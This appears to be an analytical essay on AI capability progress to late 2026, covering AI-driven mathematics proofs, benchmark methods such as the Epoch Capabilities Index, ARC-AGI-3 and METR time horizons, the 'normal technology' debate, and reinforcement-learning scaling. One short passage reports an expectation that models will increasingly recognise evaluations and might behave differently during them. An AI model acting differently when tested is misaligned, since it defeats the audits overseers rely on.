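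Even an accurate curve would not show that lower loss caused the new abilities. Mowshowitz observes that everything about the models was improving at the same time, and OpenAI matched abilities to loss levels after the fact. Perplexity is another way of expressing the loss, and *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that a model can have very low perplexity on a sequence and still predict it incorrectly. The paper also shows that perplexity does not always favour the more accurate of two models. The series is therefore good evidence that developers were surprised, but weaker evidence that loss is the quantity to watch.

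### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is the best test of how surprising the new abilities were, because the problems are old, many people had tried to solve them, and a proof is either right or wrong. Pachocki says OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year. When OpenAI switched to the model with a loss of about 0.76, groundbreaking results began to appear one after another in a Slack thread.

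Progress looks more gradual in the public record, though still very fast. In February 2026, just over six months after the Olympiad gold medals, a challenge called First Proof gave entrants one week to have their models solve ten research questions that mathematicians had chosen as unlikely to be in the training data. The models solved more than half, with varying degrees of human help, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

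In May an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can be one unit apart. In July an AI model resolved the Jacobian conjecture, a 1939 claim about when one set of polynomials can reverse the effect of another. Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'*, reports that others had verified the July result by the next morning.

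Anthropic published an attempt by Claude at the Riemann hypothesis in August. In November, Claude and the company's mathematician Levent Alpöge proved it. Mowshowitz recounts that the proof originally took 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and that Claude has since helped cut it to 76,000. Anthropic also proved that VP and VNP are different, which settles an algebraic version of the P versus NP problem but not P versus NP itself.

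An outsider following these events had more than a year of warnings, each result harder to achieve than the last, but the warnings were little help in predicting the timing. In August 2026, Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) could still describe AI models as nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians. About three months later, that judgement no longer held for solving hard problems.

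The scoring objection may well explain part of the speed. A proof is an all-or-nothing task because one false step ruins it. On a proof of 1,000 steps, a model that gets 99% of steps right would succeed about once in 23,000 attempts, while one that gets 99.9% right would succeed more than a third of the time. This calculation exaggerates the effect, because real models can check their work and backtrack, but it shows how an improvement that few ordinary tests would detect could take a model from almost always failing to regularly proving theorems. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis reached this way would still settle the question, even if nothing inside the model had changed abruptly.

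It is harder to say whether this makes the models a different kind of mathematician. The Algorithmic Bridge quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI, who said in August that the company's Astra model was not building new branches of mathematics. The November proofs don't show otherwise, because they settle questions that people had already asked. In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Collas (2026) makes the related argument that the real product of mathematical work is human understanding, and theorems are only a by-product. A proof of 17.4 million lines gives this argument some force, since a computer could certify it long before anyone could read it. But the argument concerns what mathematicians value, and it is little evidence that the models lack ability.

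Existing measurements also can't settle the question. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that calling a model a big leap or a small increment requires a measure on which one unit always means the same amount of improvement, as one degree Celsius always means the same change in temperature. Nobody has such a measure for AI, so the phrase "a different kind of system" is more useful for describing what developers and governments have to deal with than for measuring capability.

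### Uses nobody designed

The second claim, that one model serves many unplanned uses, has the strongest evidence. Ganguli and colleagues describe AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game built on GPT-3. Players found that the right inputs would make it discuss any topic, so the game gave them access to most of what GPT-3 could do. The researchers also found that language models could work as simple recommendation systems with almost no relevant training, and that larger models did this better.

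Ordinary computers can also be put to uses their makers never imagined, but somebody has to write a program for each one, whereas a user of a language model only has to ask. No developer has to decide that the use should exist, and none can test every use in advance. To illustrate the danger, Ganguli and colleagues asked language models that nobody had built for the task to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend. They think no language model should be used for this.

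Testing could become less informative as models improve. Pachocki expects today's main auditing methods to work less well at lower losses, and expects models to recognise more often that they are being evaluated. Unlike a bridge, a model that recognises a test might behave differently during it.

### Helping to build the successor

Engineers have long used computers to design better computers, so the third claim is partly a matter of degree. As the previous section described, there is good evidence that AI already speeds up research at Anthropic, but the evidence elsewhere is mixed. Pachocki attributes most of the steep fall in OpenAI's loss during 2026 to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation. However, he says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models.

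He thinks that pretraining research could see a rapid series of discoveries like the one in mathematics as soon as 2027, because people in deep learning have also missed simple insights for years at a time. The analogy is imperfect, as he partly acknowledges, because deep learning relies more on experiments. A model can check a proof in Lean within hours or days, but it can't determine whether a new training method works at full scale until someone uses the compute needed to test it.

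Genewein and colleagues describe how, if the feedback were strong enough, better AI would speed up the research that produces still better AI, and the growth rate itself would rise. They add that friction usually bends such curves into an S-shape long before growth becomes uncontrolled, and that nobody knows where the friction would begin here. So far there is less evidence for this claim than for the others, though its consequences would be the largest.

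### "AI as Normal Technology"

The best-known reply to all three claims is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control and that it will change society over decades. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word does not mean unimportant. *Prospect* contrasts them with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who warns that AI's goals may be unknowable and dangerous.

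They distinguish four stages that the phrase "AI progress" lumps together. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people adopt the products, and organisations rearrange their work around them. Each stage has its own pace. Factories had electric motors for decades before owners redesigned buildings and jobs to take advantage of them. In hospitals and courts, safety rules and liability slow adoption further, usually for good reasons. Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor, in *Is AI progress slowing down?*, had already called the connection between better abilities and social or economic impact "extremely weak".

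They can make this reply and still accept that abilities are unpredictable. In the same article, written in late 2024, they expected inference compute to bring rapid gains that would be unpredictable and uneven across fields, which was a good forecast. They argue that a surprising ability has few consequences until someone builds it into a product that others will trust. Unplanned uses also fit their account, since electricity had many. Even AI that improves itself would have to wait for customers, regulators and managers.

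Events in 2026 give this view some support. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has so far changed little outside mathematics. Mowshowitz, who is not sceptical about AI, reports that purchases by AI agents grew 80-fold in three months, but from too small a base to noticeably affect the wider economy. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if the computing cost of a fixed task falls fourfold a year, a job that costs $1 billion today will cost about $250,000 in six years. Even at that rate, only a few organisations could afford such work for years.

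The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, thinks the essay it criticizes is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That explains the essay's appeal but doesn't address its argument. A better objection is that some uses of AI can matter before they spread. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI system that found nearly a thousand ways for someone with limited access to a Linux computer to gain greater privileges, and drafted patches for them. Slow adoption makes the problem worse, since defenders have to install those patches on many machines, while an attacker needs only one flaw and one computer that nobody has updated.

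AI research is a second exception, because the developer is also the first user. If a new model is useful for designing experiments, the company can start using it the same day, without waiting for a regulator or persuading a sceptical buyer. The delays that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on are therefore shortest in AI research, where the remaining constraints are the supply of chips and the time that experiments take.

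Their account is therefore convincing about how fast most workplaces will change, but much less convincing about what a developer should check before releasing a model, or even using it internally. A hospital's caution about adopting a model does not protect against abilities that the developer has not yet discovered.

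## Do models have one general ability or many separate skills?

If strength on one kind of task reliably came with strength on others, developers could predict more about a new model. The case for general intelligence also depends on whether this is true, because general intelligence requires broad abilities that carry over to unfamiliar work. Test results provide some evidence for both a general ability and separate skills. A model that beats another on one test usually beats it on most others, but the leading models still make mistakes that few people would.

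### One scale for models and tests

Averaging test scores is a poor way to measure breadth because developers run their models on different tests, and each test can distinguish between models only within a limited range of ability. Epoch AI points out that a bad model and an extremely bad one can both score 0%.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this with item response theory, which education researchers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Each model has a capability, C. Each test has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The formula is

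expected score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−α(C − D)</sup>)

A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score changes on either side of that point.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes two tests with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes, which measure how sharply the expected score rises with capability. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. GPT-5 has a capability of 150, which is 4.6 above the difficulty. Its expected score on ARC-AGI is therefore 1/(1 + e<sup>−0.21 × 4.6</sup>), or 72%. The same calculation gives 59% on WeirdML.

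| Model and capability | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 130 | 23% | 4% |
| GPT-5, 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Any model at 174 | 91% | over 99% |

ARC-AGI separates the first two models far better than WeirdML does, but it could hardly tell a model at 174 from a stronger one.

Epoch AI starts with only the scores and uses software to search for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that fit them best. Two models can be compared without a shared test if other models link the tests they took. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included. Some earlier combined measures, including one by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), assumed a relationship between performance and either training compute or task length. Ho and colleagues, who developed the method behind the ECI, assumed neither relationship, so they did not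 build the steady rise they found over time into the formula.

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

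The two fixed scores set the scale, which has no maximum and no meaningful zero. The last two intervals overlap almost completely, so their order means little. Epoch AI found that the leading score had risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason at length. In November 2026, it gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, five points above the previous best, GPT-6 Astra. Later that month, it reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied that record.

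### The common factor

Ho and colleagues give each model a single number that predicts its test scores well, though they acknowledge that one number can't fully describe a model. On average, it accounted for 71% of the variation in scores on tests with more than 25 results, and 81% on tests with more than 40. It also closely tracked the models' time horizons, the length of task they can complete.

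Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. When Epoch AI compared the rankings from pairs of tests, the median correlation was 0.73, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. The correlation was similar whether the two tests covered the same field or different ones, such as mathematics and coding.

Another method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, this sum captured about half of the variance. The main weights were all positive and fairly similar, ranging from 0.19 for the hardest level of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. A model with a high sum therefore tends to do well on all of these tests.

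The second component was much smaller and only borderline distinguishable from noise. Models scored high on it if they were good at operating computers and carrying out long tasks but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The article calls it "Claudiness" because the five highest values all belonged to Claude models, while the five lowest belonged to OpenAI models. This fits Ho and colleagues' finding that Claude models were strong at coding and weak with images. Google's Gemini models showed the reverse pattern.

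Studies disagree on the number of factors. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, in 2023 Burnell and colleagues found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while Ilic found one. The blog attributes the disagreement partly to the choice of tests. Psychologists spent decades working out which tests cover most of human intelligence, and AI may need a different set, just as children need different tests from adults.

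### Why scores rise together

Some of the agreement between tests comes from comparing old models with new ones. In a primary school, children with bigger feet also know more words, because both increase with age. One of Epoch AI's tests has results for models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and Opus would score higher than GPT-2 XL on almost any test. Correlations should be lower among models released in the same few months. Epoch AI also filled many gaps in the data for its component analysis with estimates from similar results, which may have made the scores look more orderly than they were.

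Most of the tests also share a format, a well-defined problem with a fixed way of marking the answer, so skill at that kind of exercise could raise scores on all of them.

Even if the common factor is real, it could have two explanations, which Epoch AI calls "deep" and "contingent". In a deep world, one underlying ability determines performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a contingent world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers work on each one and the scores rise together. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

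Past systems have fitted both descriptions. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else. Early language models learned from largely unsorted web text and overtook programs that researchers had built for particular language tasks. Epoch AI treats the Claude pattern as some evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. It sees stronger evidence in the large sums that developers spend on practice tasks for particular industries. But a company might buy these tasks even if skills carried over well, since direct practice could still be the quickest way to improve.

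A third explanation comes from a 2006 psychology model by Han van der Maas and colleagues, described in the newsletter Notes from the Circus, in which separate mental processes help one another develop. A child who improves at one tends to improve at the others, so test scores become correlated without any single ability behind them. Something similar could happen in language models, where training on code seems to improve reasoning in ordinary language. In that case, skills would carry over only between tasks that have something in common.

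The explanations lead to different forecasts. If one general ability drives all the scores, a better training method should also improve performance on tasks the models weren't trained on. If developers have to produce each improvement separately, models can still become very broad, but only while funding for data and compute continues. Epoch AI suggests testing models on unusual tasks that they cannot have seen in training, and checking whether the results match their general scores. This is difficult for outsiders because they don't know what the models have seen.

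### An uneven profile

*A Definition of AGI* compares models with people instead of with each other. It uses the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a standard account of human abilities that places a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow skills at the bottom. It adapts tests of these abilities for AI and combines the results into an AGI score, on which 100% represents a well-educated adult.

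The score gives equal weight to ten areas: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing, and speed. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes the systems of 2024 and 2025 as highly proficient in areas that depend on knowledge but critically deficient in more basic abilities, especially storing long-term memories. They therefore did not meet the definition, which requires parity in every area.

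Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. A system that scored 90% on speed and zero on storing memories would gain nine points for speed and lose only ten for memory storage. Reynolds doubts that a system that retains nothing between sessions deserves to be called generally intelligent, and says many current models have this limitation. They compensate by rereading very long conversations or looking things up in an external store.

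*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes a score that penalises weak areas more heavily. It uses a generalised mean, which for ten areas with scores s<sub>1</sub> to s<sub>10</sub> is

AGI<sub>p</sub> = ((s<sub>1</sub><sup>p</sup> + … + s<sub>10</sub><sup>p</sup>) / 10)<sup>1/p</sup>

With p = 1 this is the ordinary average, and lowering p makes the weakest areas count for more. Suppose one system scores 80% in nine areas and 10% in the tenth, while another scores 60% in all ten.

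| Value of p | Uneven system | Even system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary average) | 73% | 60% |
| approaching 0 (geometric mean) | 65% | 60% |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 47% | 60% |

The choice of p thus determines which system is more general. The argument for a low value is that human abilities depend on one another, so a severe deficit in one usually causes problems elsewhere. That may be less true of software, since a company can give a model with poor memory a file of notes, though how much this helps will vary from job to job.

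Vision is another weak area. *HumanSightBench* (2026) tests models on 2,876 short questions in seven categories, including reading text in images and following moving objects. Each question was first checked to confirm that people could answer it, and ambiguous questions were removed so that errors would reflect poor perception instead of a misunderstanding. The models still had consistent weaknesses.

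Models look uneven when they are tested on tasks that people find easy, but people would look just as uneven on tasks that models do well, such as answering exam questions in 57 subjects. Jaggedness therefore depends partly on whose abilities are the standard. Human abilities are still a reasonable standard for judging whether AI could take over human work, because people designed that work around them.

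### Skill, and the ability to acquire it

François Chollet, who devised ARC-AGI, thinks most tests measure the wrong thing. He defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, not skill at a particular task. If two players reach the same standard at an unfamiliar game, one after ten rounds and the other after ten million, they are equally skilled, but the first is much better at learning. Developers can often make a model more skilled by training it on more data, so a high score on a familiar kind of test may be weak evidence of how the model would cope with a new one.

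ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI tests, applies this distinction in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which defines AGI as a system that can learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This definition is stricter in one respect than matching a well-educated adult's test scores, because a model could match them after far more practice than any adult has had.

Each puzzle in the first two versions of ARC-AGI has a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who took the private part of ARC-AGI-1 scored 97% and 98%. For ARC-AGI-2, the organisers kept only puzzles that at least two untrained members of the public had solved. Between two and ten people attempted each one, so some people can solve each puzzle,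 but an average person would probably miss some.

| Test | Date | System | Score | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | o3, within the cost limit | 75.7% | under $10,000 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | o3, with more computation | 87.5% | above the limit |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | contest winner | 24.0% | $0.20 per puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2026 | contest winner | 91.25% | |
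| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.37% | |
| ARC-AGI-3 | May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| ARC-AGI-3 | later in 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard setup | 62.7% | $26,098 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | later in 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's memory tools | 99.9% | $18,817 |

Preparation played some part in the earlier results. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* notes that OpenAI had trained o3 on 75% of the public practice puzzles. ARC-AGI-2 took longer to solve, but *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% in that year's contest. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, used open-source AI with no internet access, according to the press release *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026). A model with only 76 million parameters, far fewer than GPT-3 has, was trained from scratch and reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard,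 so a fair amount of skill at these puzzles doesn't require a large, broadly trained model.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with simple turn-based games. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The score is based on how many actions the player needs compared with people. The organisers square the ratio, so a model that takes twice as many actions as people earns a quarter of the credit. The Decoder reported that every leading model scored below 1% at launch. One setup scored 97.1% in a game it already knew and 0% in an unfamiliar one, which illustrates Chollet's distinction between skill and learning.

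Semafor reported at the time that Chollet would regard a rapid rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores as real progress towards AGI. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported no rise by May, but within months GPT-6 Astra had solved nearly all of the benchmark.

A change in scoring explains little of the jump. The first human baseline was the second-best of ten players. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* found this too sensitive to luck, because a player who made one bad early choice could no longer finish in the minimum number of actions. The organisers now use the median of the players who completed the level. If that player needs twice as many actions as the second-best, the new rule would at most quadruple a model's score, which would raise GPT-5.5's from 0.43% to about 1.7% at most.

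Astra learned the games in fewer moves than people did. With OpenAI's memory tools and the highest reasoning setting, it beat the median player on 96% of levels and used about half as many actions on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage in the number of actions needed. Its staff found that Astra wrote itself compact notes in an algebraic shorthand it had invented. The notes recorded where objects were, how they behaved and which moves to make next, in effect serving as a small world model for each game.

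Astra is well behind people by other measures of efficiency. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, so the cost of Astra's best run would have paid for nearly 1,500 attempts, many times the number of games in the test. The comparison with people also leaves out what each side brought to the test. Astra had already learned from an enormous body of text, while human players had their childhood experience and whatever evolution gave them. Whether Astra learns as efficiently as a person therefore depends on how much of this background is counted, and Chollet's definition is hard to apply until someone settles that.

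OpenAI's memory tools raised Astra's score from 62.7% to 98.6% at the same reasoning setting. In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it writes. OpenAI's tools also preserve its hidden reasoning between moves and compress long conversations. The improvement fits the weakness in long-term memory that *A Definition of AGI* identified, and suggests that software around the model can compensate for much of that weakness, at least over the length of a game.

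The latest results show the same gap. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the memory tools and 70.3% without them, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%, respectively. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score in the standard setup, 81.2%. It and GPT-6.2 Astra have almost the same ECI, so models with similar scores on even a good general measure can differ by more than ten points on a particular test.

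ARC-AGI-3 is close to the unusual, unseen test that Epoch AI wanted, and its results suggest that models' skills carry over to new tasks. The models worked out how to play private games they had not seen before. The test is imperfect because developers knew the format and could have trained on the public games or similar ones. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not call it AGI, which is consistent with its statement at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The benchmark's next version, planned for early 2027, will focus on inventing new ideas.

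### Is intelligence a quantity?

All these tests produce a number, but some critics deny that it measures an amount of anything. The essay in Notes from the Circus builds on a 1997 paper by the psychologist Joel Michell, who argued that an attribute is a quantity only if larger amounts are made up of smaller ones. Length meets this condition because two one-metre planks laid end to end are as long as one two-metre plank. Michell complained that psychologists began measuring mental abilities without first showing that they meet it too.

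An IQ score gives a person's position relative to a group, so someone with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 70. The Mohs scale is also a ranking, which orders minerals by which can scratch which. Corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard.

The ECI has a similar problem. Epoch AI says that a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but this follows from the S-shaped curve it chose. A different curve could rank the models in the same order but space them differently. Epoch AI also says that a score means nothing by itself and that other things people care about may not rise with it.

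Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter tried to avoid human tests altogether. After collecting some 70 definitions of intelligence, they proposed a formula in 2007:

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V<sub>μ</sub>(π)

Here π is an agent, μ is any environment that a computer could simulate, and V is the agent's expected reward in that environment. K is the length of the shortest program that produces the environment, so simple environments count for more. Nobody can compute the result exactly. A deeper problem is that the length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. In 2015 Hutter and Jan Leike proved that changing this reference computer can reorder the agents, and can even give an agent that does nothing a score close to the maximum.

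The best reply to the claim that intelligence can't be ranked dates from 1904, when Charles Spearman found that children who scored high on one mental test usually scored high on the others. The pattern has held ever since, and anyone who makes that claim has to explain it. The essay accepts the pattern but points to the model by van der Maas and colleagues, which produces it without a single underlying quantity. That is a fair answer to someone who infers such a quantity from the correlations, but it doesn't make the rankings less useful. Jewellers can tell from the Mohs scale that diamond will scratch topaz, even though the scale's steps are uneven.

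Most of the evidence about breadth needs only rankings or counts. Whether or not intelligence comes in amounts, a model can complete more of a set of unfamiliar games than last year's model did, or fail at fewer kinds of task that people find easy. The objection that intelligence doesn't come in amounts is a much bigger problem for claims that it rises in equal steps. Sam Altman made such a claim when he said that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources put into it. Leopold Aschenbrenner made another in *Situational Awareness*, where he compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, then extended a straight line to AGI by 2027. School years measure a child's progress along a path that most children follow in the same order. GPT-4 could discuss university subjects and still make mistakes that a much younger child would not, so its position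 on that path was never clear enough to extrapolate from.

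## Do gains on tasks a computer can check carry over to open-ended work?

Most of the recent gains came on tasks with a clear test of success, such as proving a theorem, writing a program that passes its tests, or winning a game. Much professional work has no such test, and experts can disagree about whether it was done well. This matters because reinforcement learning, the source of much of the progress since 2024, requires a way to score a model's work.

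### Learning from a checker

In its simplest form, training on a mathematics problem goes as follows:

1. The model writes several complete attempts at the problem, say 16. The attempts differ because it picks each token partly at random.
2. A program compares each final answer with the known one and gives 1 for a match and 0 for anything else.
3. The software subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score. If four of the 16 are right, the average is 0.25, so each correct attempt gets +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25.
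4. It then adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in the positive attempts more probable and those in the negative attempts less probable.
5. The process repeats with many thousands of other problems.

Training doesn't grade the individual steps, but a useful habit, such as checking a sum, becomes more common over many problems because it turns up more often in correct attempts than in wrong ones. If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, or all succeed, their scores don't differ and the model learns nothing from them. Developers therefore need problems that the model solves only some of the time.

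Mathematics and code suit this method because checking an answer is quick, takes little effort and gives a result that is fairly hard to dispute. A program can run a set of software tests in seconds, and the proof assistant Lean can verify a proof that no person has read. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) contrasts these tasks with choosing a new research direction. A laboratory might wait a year to learn whether a direction was good, and even then one success could be luck.

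Even a perfect checker gives a model little information per attempt. A pass or fail carries at most one bit, whether the attempt ran to 100 tokens or 100,000. If the model succeeds once in a hundred attempts, the average is only about 0.08 bits. In pretraining, the model gets a correction at every token. Toby Ord estimated in 2025 that reinforcement learning offers between a thousand and a million times less information per hour of training than pretraining does. His estimate concerns the most a model could learn and doesn't measure how useful the information is. One bit about whether a proof works may be more useful than many bits about punctuation.

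### Similar loss, very different ability

In a December 2026 post on measuring capabilities, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | about the same as GPT-4o and o3 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about the same as GPT-4o and o1 | 149 |
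| GPT-4.5 | lower than the other three | 137 |

GPT-4.5, the larger model that disappointed many users, gained ten points over GPT-4o. The reasoning model o3 gained 22 points with hardly any change in loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Some of the rest comes from inference compute, because o3 reasons at length before it answers, although reinforcement learning also taught it to use that reasoning well.

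Time horizons, which measure the length of task a model can complete, show a gain of similar size. METR (2026) put GPT-4o at five or six minutes and o3 at about two hours, roughly a twentyfold increase. But most of METR's test consists of software tasks with automatic scoring, and the capability index also relies on problems with fixed answers. Both measures are therefore good evidence that reinforcement learning works on the kinds of task used in training, but much weaker evidence that the gains extend to other kinds.

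### What more reinforcement learning buys

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 chip-hours measuring how performance improves with this kind of training. Pretraining loss roughly follows a power law, but they found that success rates follow an S-shaped curve:

R = R<sub>0</sub> + (A − R<sub>0</sub>) / (1 + (C<sub>mid</sub>/C)<sup>B</sup>)

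R<sub>0</sub> is the success rate before training, A is the ceiling, and C is the compute spent. C<sub>mid</sub> is the compute needed for half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the success rate rises. Suppose a model starts at 20%, the ceiling is 60%, B is 1 and the midpoint is 10,000 chip-hours. The model reaches 24% after 1,000 hours, 40% after 10,000, 56% after 100,000 and just under 60% after a million. The first two tenfold increases in compute add 16 points each, and the third adds fewer than four.

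The team used early results to predict how a run of 100,000 chip-hours would turn out, so reinforcement learning can be about as predictable as pretraining. Some choices of method changed only how quickly a run approached its performance ceiling, while others changed the ceiling, so a plateau with one method doesn't prove that reinforcement learning has reached its limit. The team also measured success on problems like those in training, so the ceilings they found don't show how well models can do other work.

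Ord reached a more pessimistic view from OpenAI's published charts for o1. He estimated that matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute would take about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning, and that a step like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 might take a million times more. These are rough readings of charts for one model, and OpenAI did not disclose the compute amounts behind them. Khatri's team also showed that better training recipes can shift the curve. Still, the basic worry is reasonable, because a developer can increase a small budget tenfold only a limited number of times.

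If reinforcement learning uses 1% of training compute, using ten times as much for it raises the total by 9%. If it already uses half, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. For this reason, *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of spending. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had already noted that large increases in reinforcement learning had brought steady progress but no very large jumps. He had thought time horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025, but they fell far short.

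No slowdown was visible by November 2026, but that doesn't refute the prediction of one. OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling again in the same period, which could have offset weaker returns elsewhere.

### New abilities, or old ones made reliable?

Reinforcement learning can only reward what a model already does at least occasionally. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether it ever lets a model solve problems that its base model can't. They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was right. The trained models did better than their base models when each had one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had many, often hundreds.

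A hypothetical example with two problems shows how this can happen. The base model solves the first problem 10% of the time and the second 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 6% to 45%. But the base model will almost certainly solve both problems if given 256 attempts at each, while the trained model will solve only the first. Training has made the model more reliable but narrowed the range of problems it can solve. Yue and colleagues found that this was the usual pattern, whereas learning from a stronger model's answers could add new ways of reasoning.

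Two later papers weakened this conclusion. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) pointed out that a base model can reach the right number by faulty reasoning, especially with hundreds of guesses. When they counted only attempts whose reasoning was also sound, the trained models kept their advantage over the base models. Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia (*ProRL*, 2025) trained a model for much longer on more varied tasks, and it solved some problems that the base model had failed on every attempt.

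The distinction between sharpening an old ability and adding a new one also becomes less useful as tasks get longer, because a small gain in accuracy at each step can turn almost certain failure into regular success. This could be described as sharpening, since the weaker model occasionally succeeded, but only the stronger model would be useful. The mathematical results of 2026 are hard to describe as just retrieving something the base model could already do, though they don't show how much came from reinforcement learning and how much from better pretraining.

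If Yue is right that reinforcement learning mainly strengthens habits that led to correct answers in mathematics and code, it should help with other tasks to the extent that the same habits work there. Breaking a problem into parts and checking for contradictions are useful almost anywhere, but working until a test passes is less useful for open-ended tasks that have no test.

### How METR measures time horizons

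METR, the nonprofit evaluator, has the best-known measure of progress on long tasks. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined the 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR pays skilled programmers to do tasks and records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits an S-shaped curve:

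success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>k</sup>)

Here t is the time a task takes a human, h is the model's 50% horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Claude Mythos Preview, from early 2026, had a horizon of about 16 hours at 50% success and four hours at 80%, which corresponds to k = 1.

The horizon measures how hard a task is by how long it takes people. A 16-hour horizon does not mean that the model works alone for 16 hours, as one of the measure's creators explains in notes published by METR (2026), and models usually finish much faster than people. Nor does it mean that a company can hand over every task shorter than 16 hours. Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a low bar, since unreliability is the main weakness of these systems. The curve is consistent with his objection,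 because with k = 1 the model would reach a 99% success rate only on tasks that take people about ten minutes or less. This figure is an extrapolation, since measuring it properly would take around 300 very different tasks at each length.

The rate of improvement depends on which models count. METR's January 2026 revision enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and gave these results:

| Models included | Doubling time | Equivalent growth per year |
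|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
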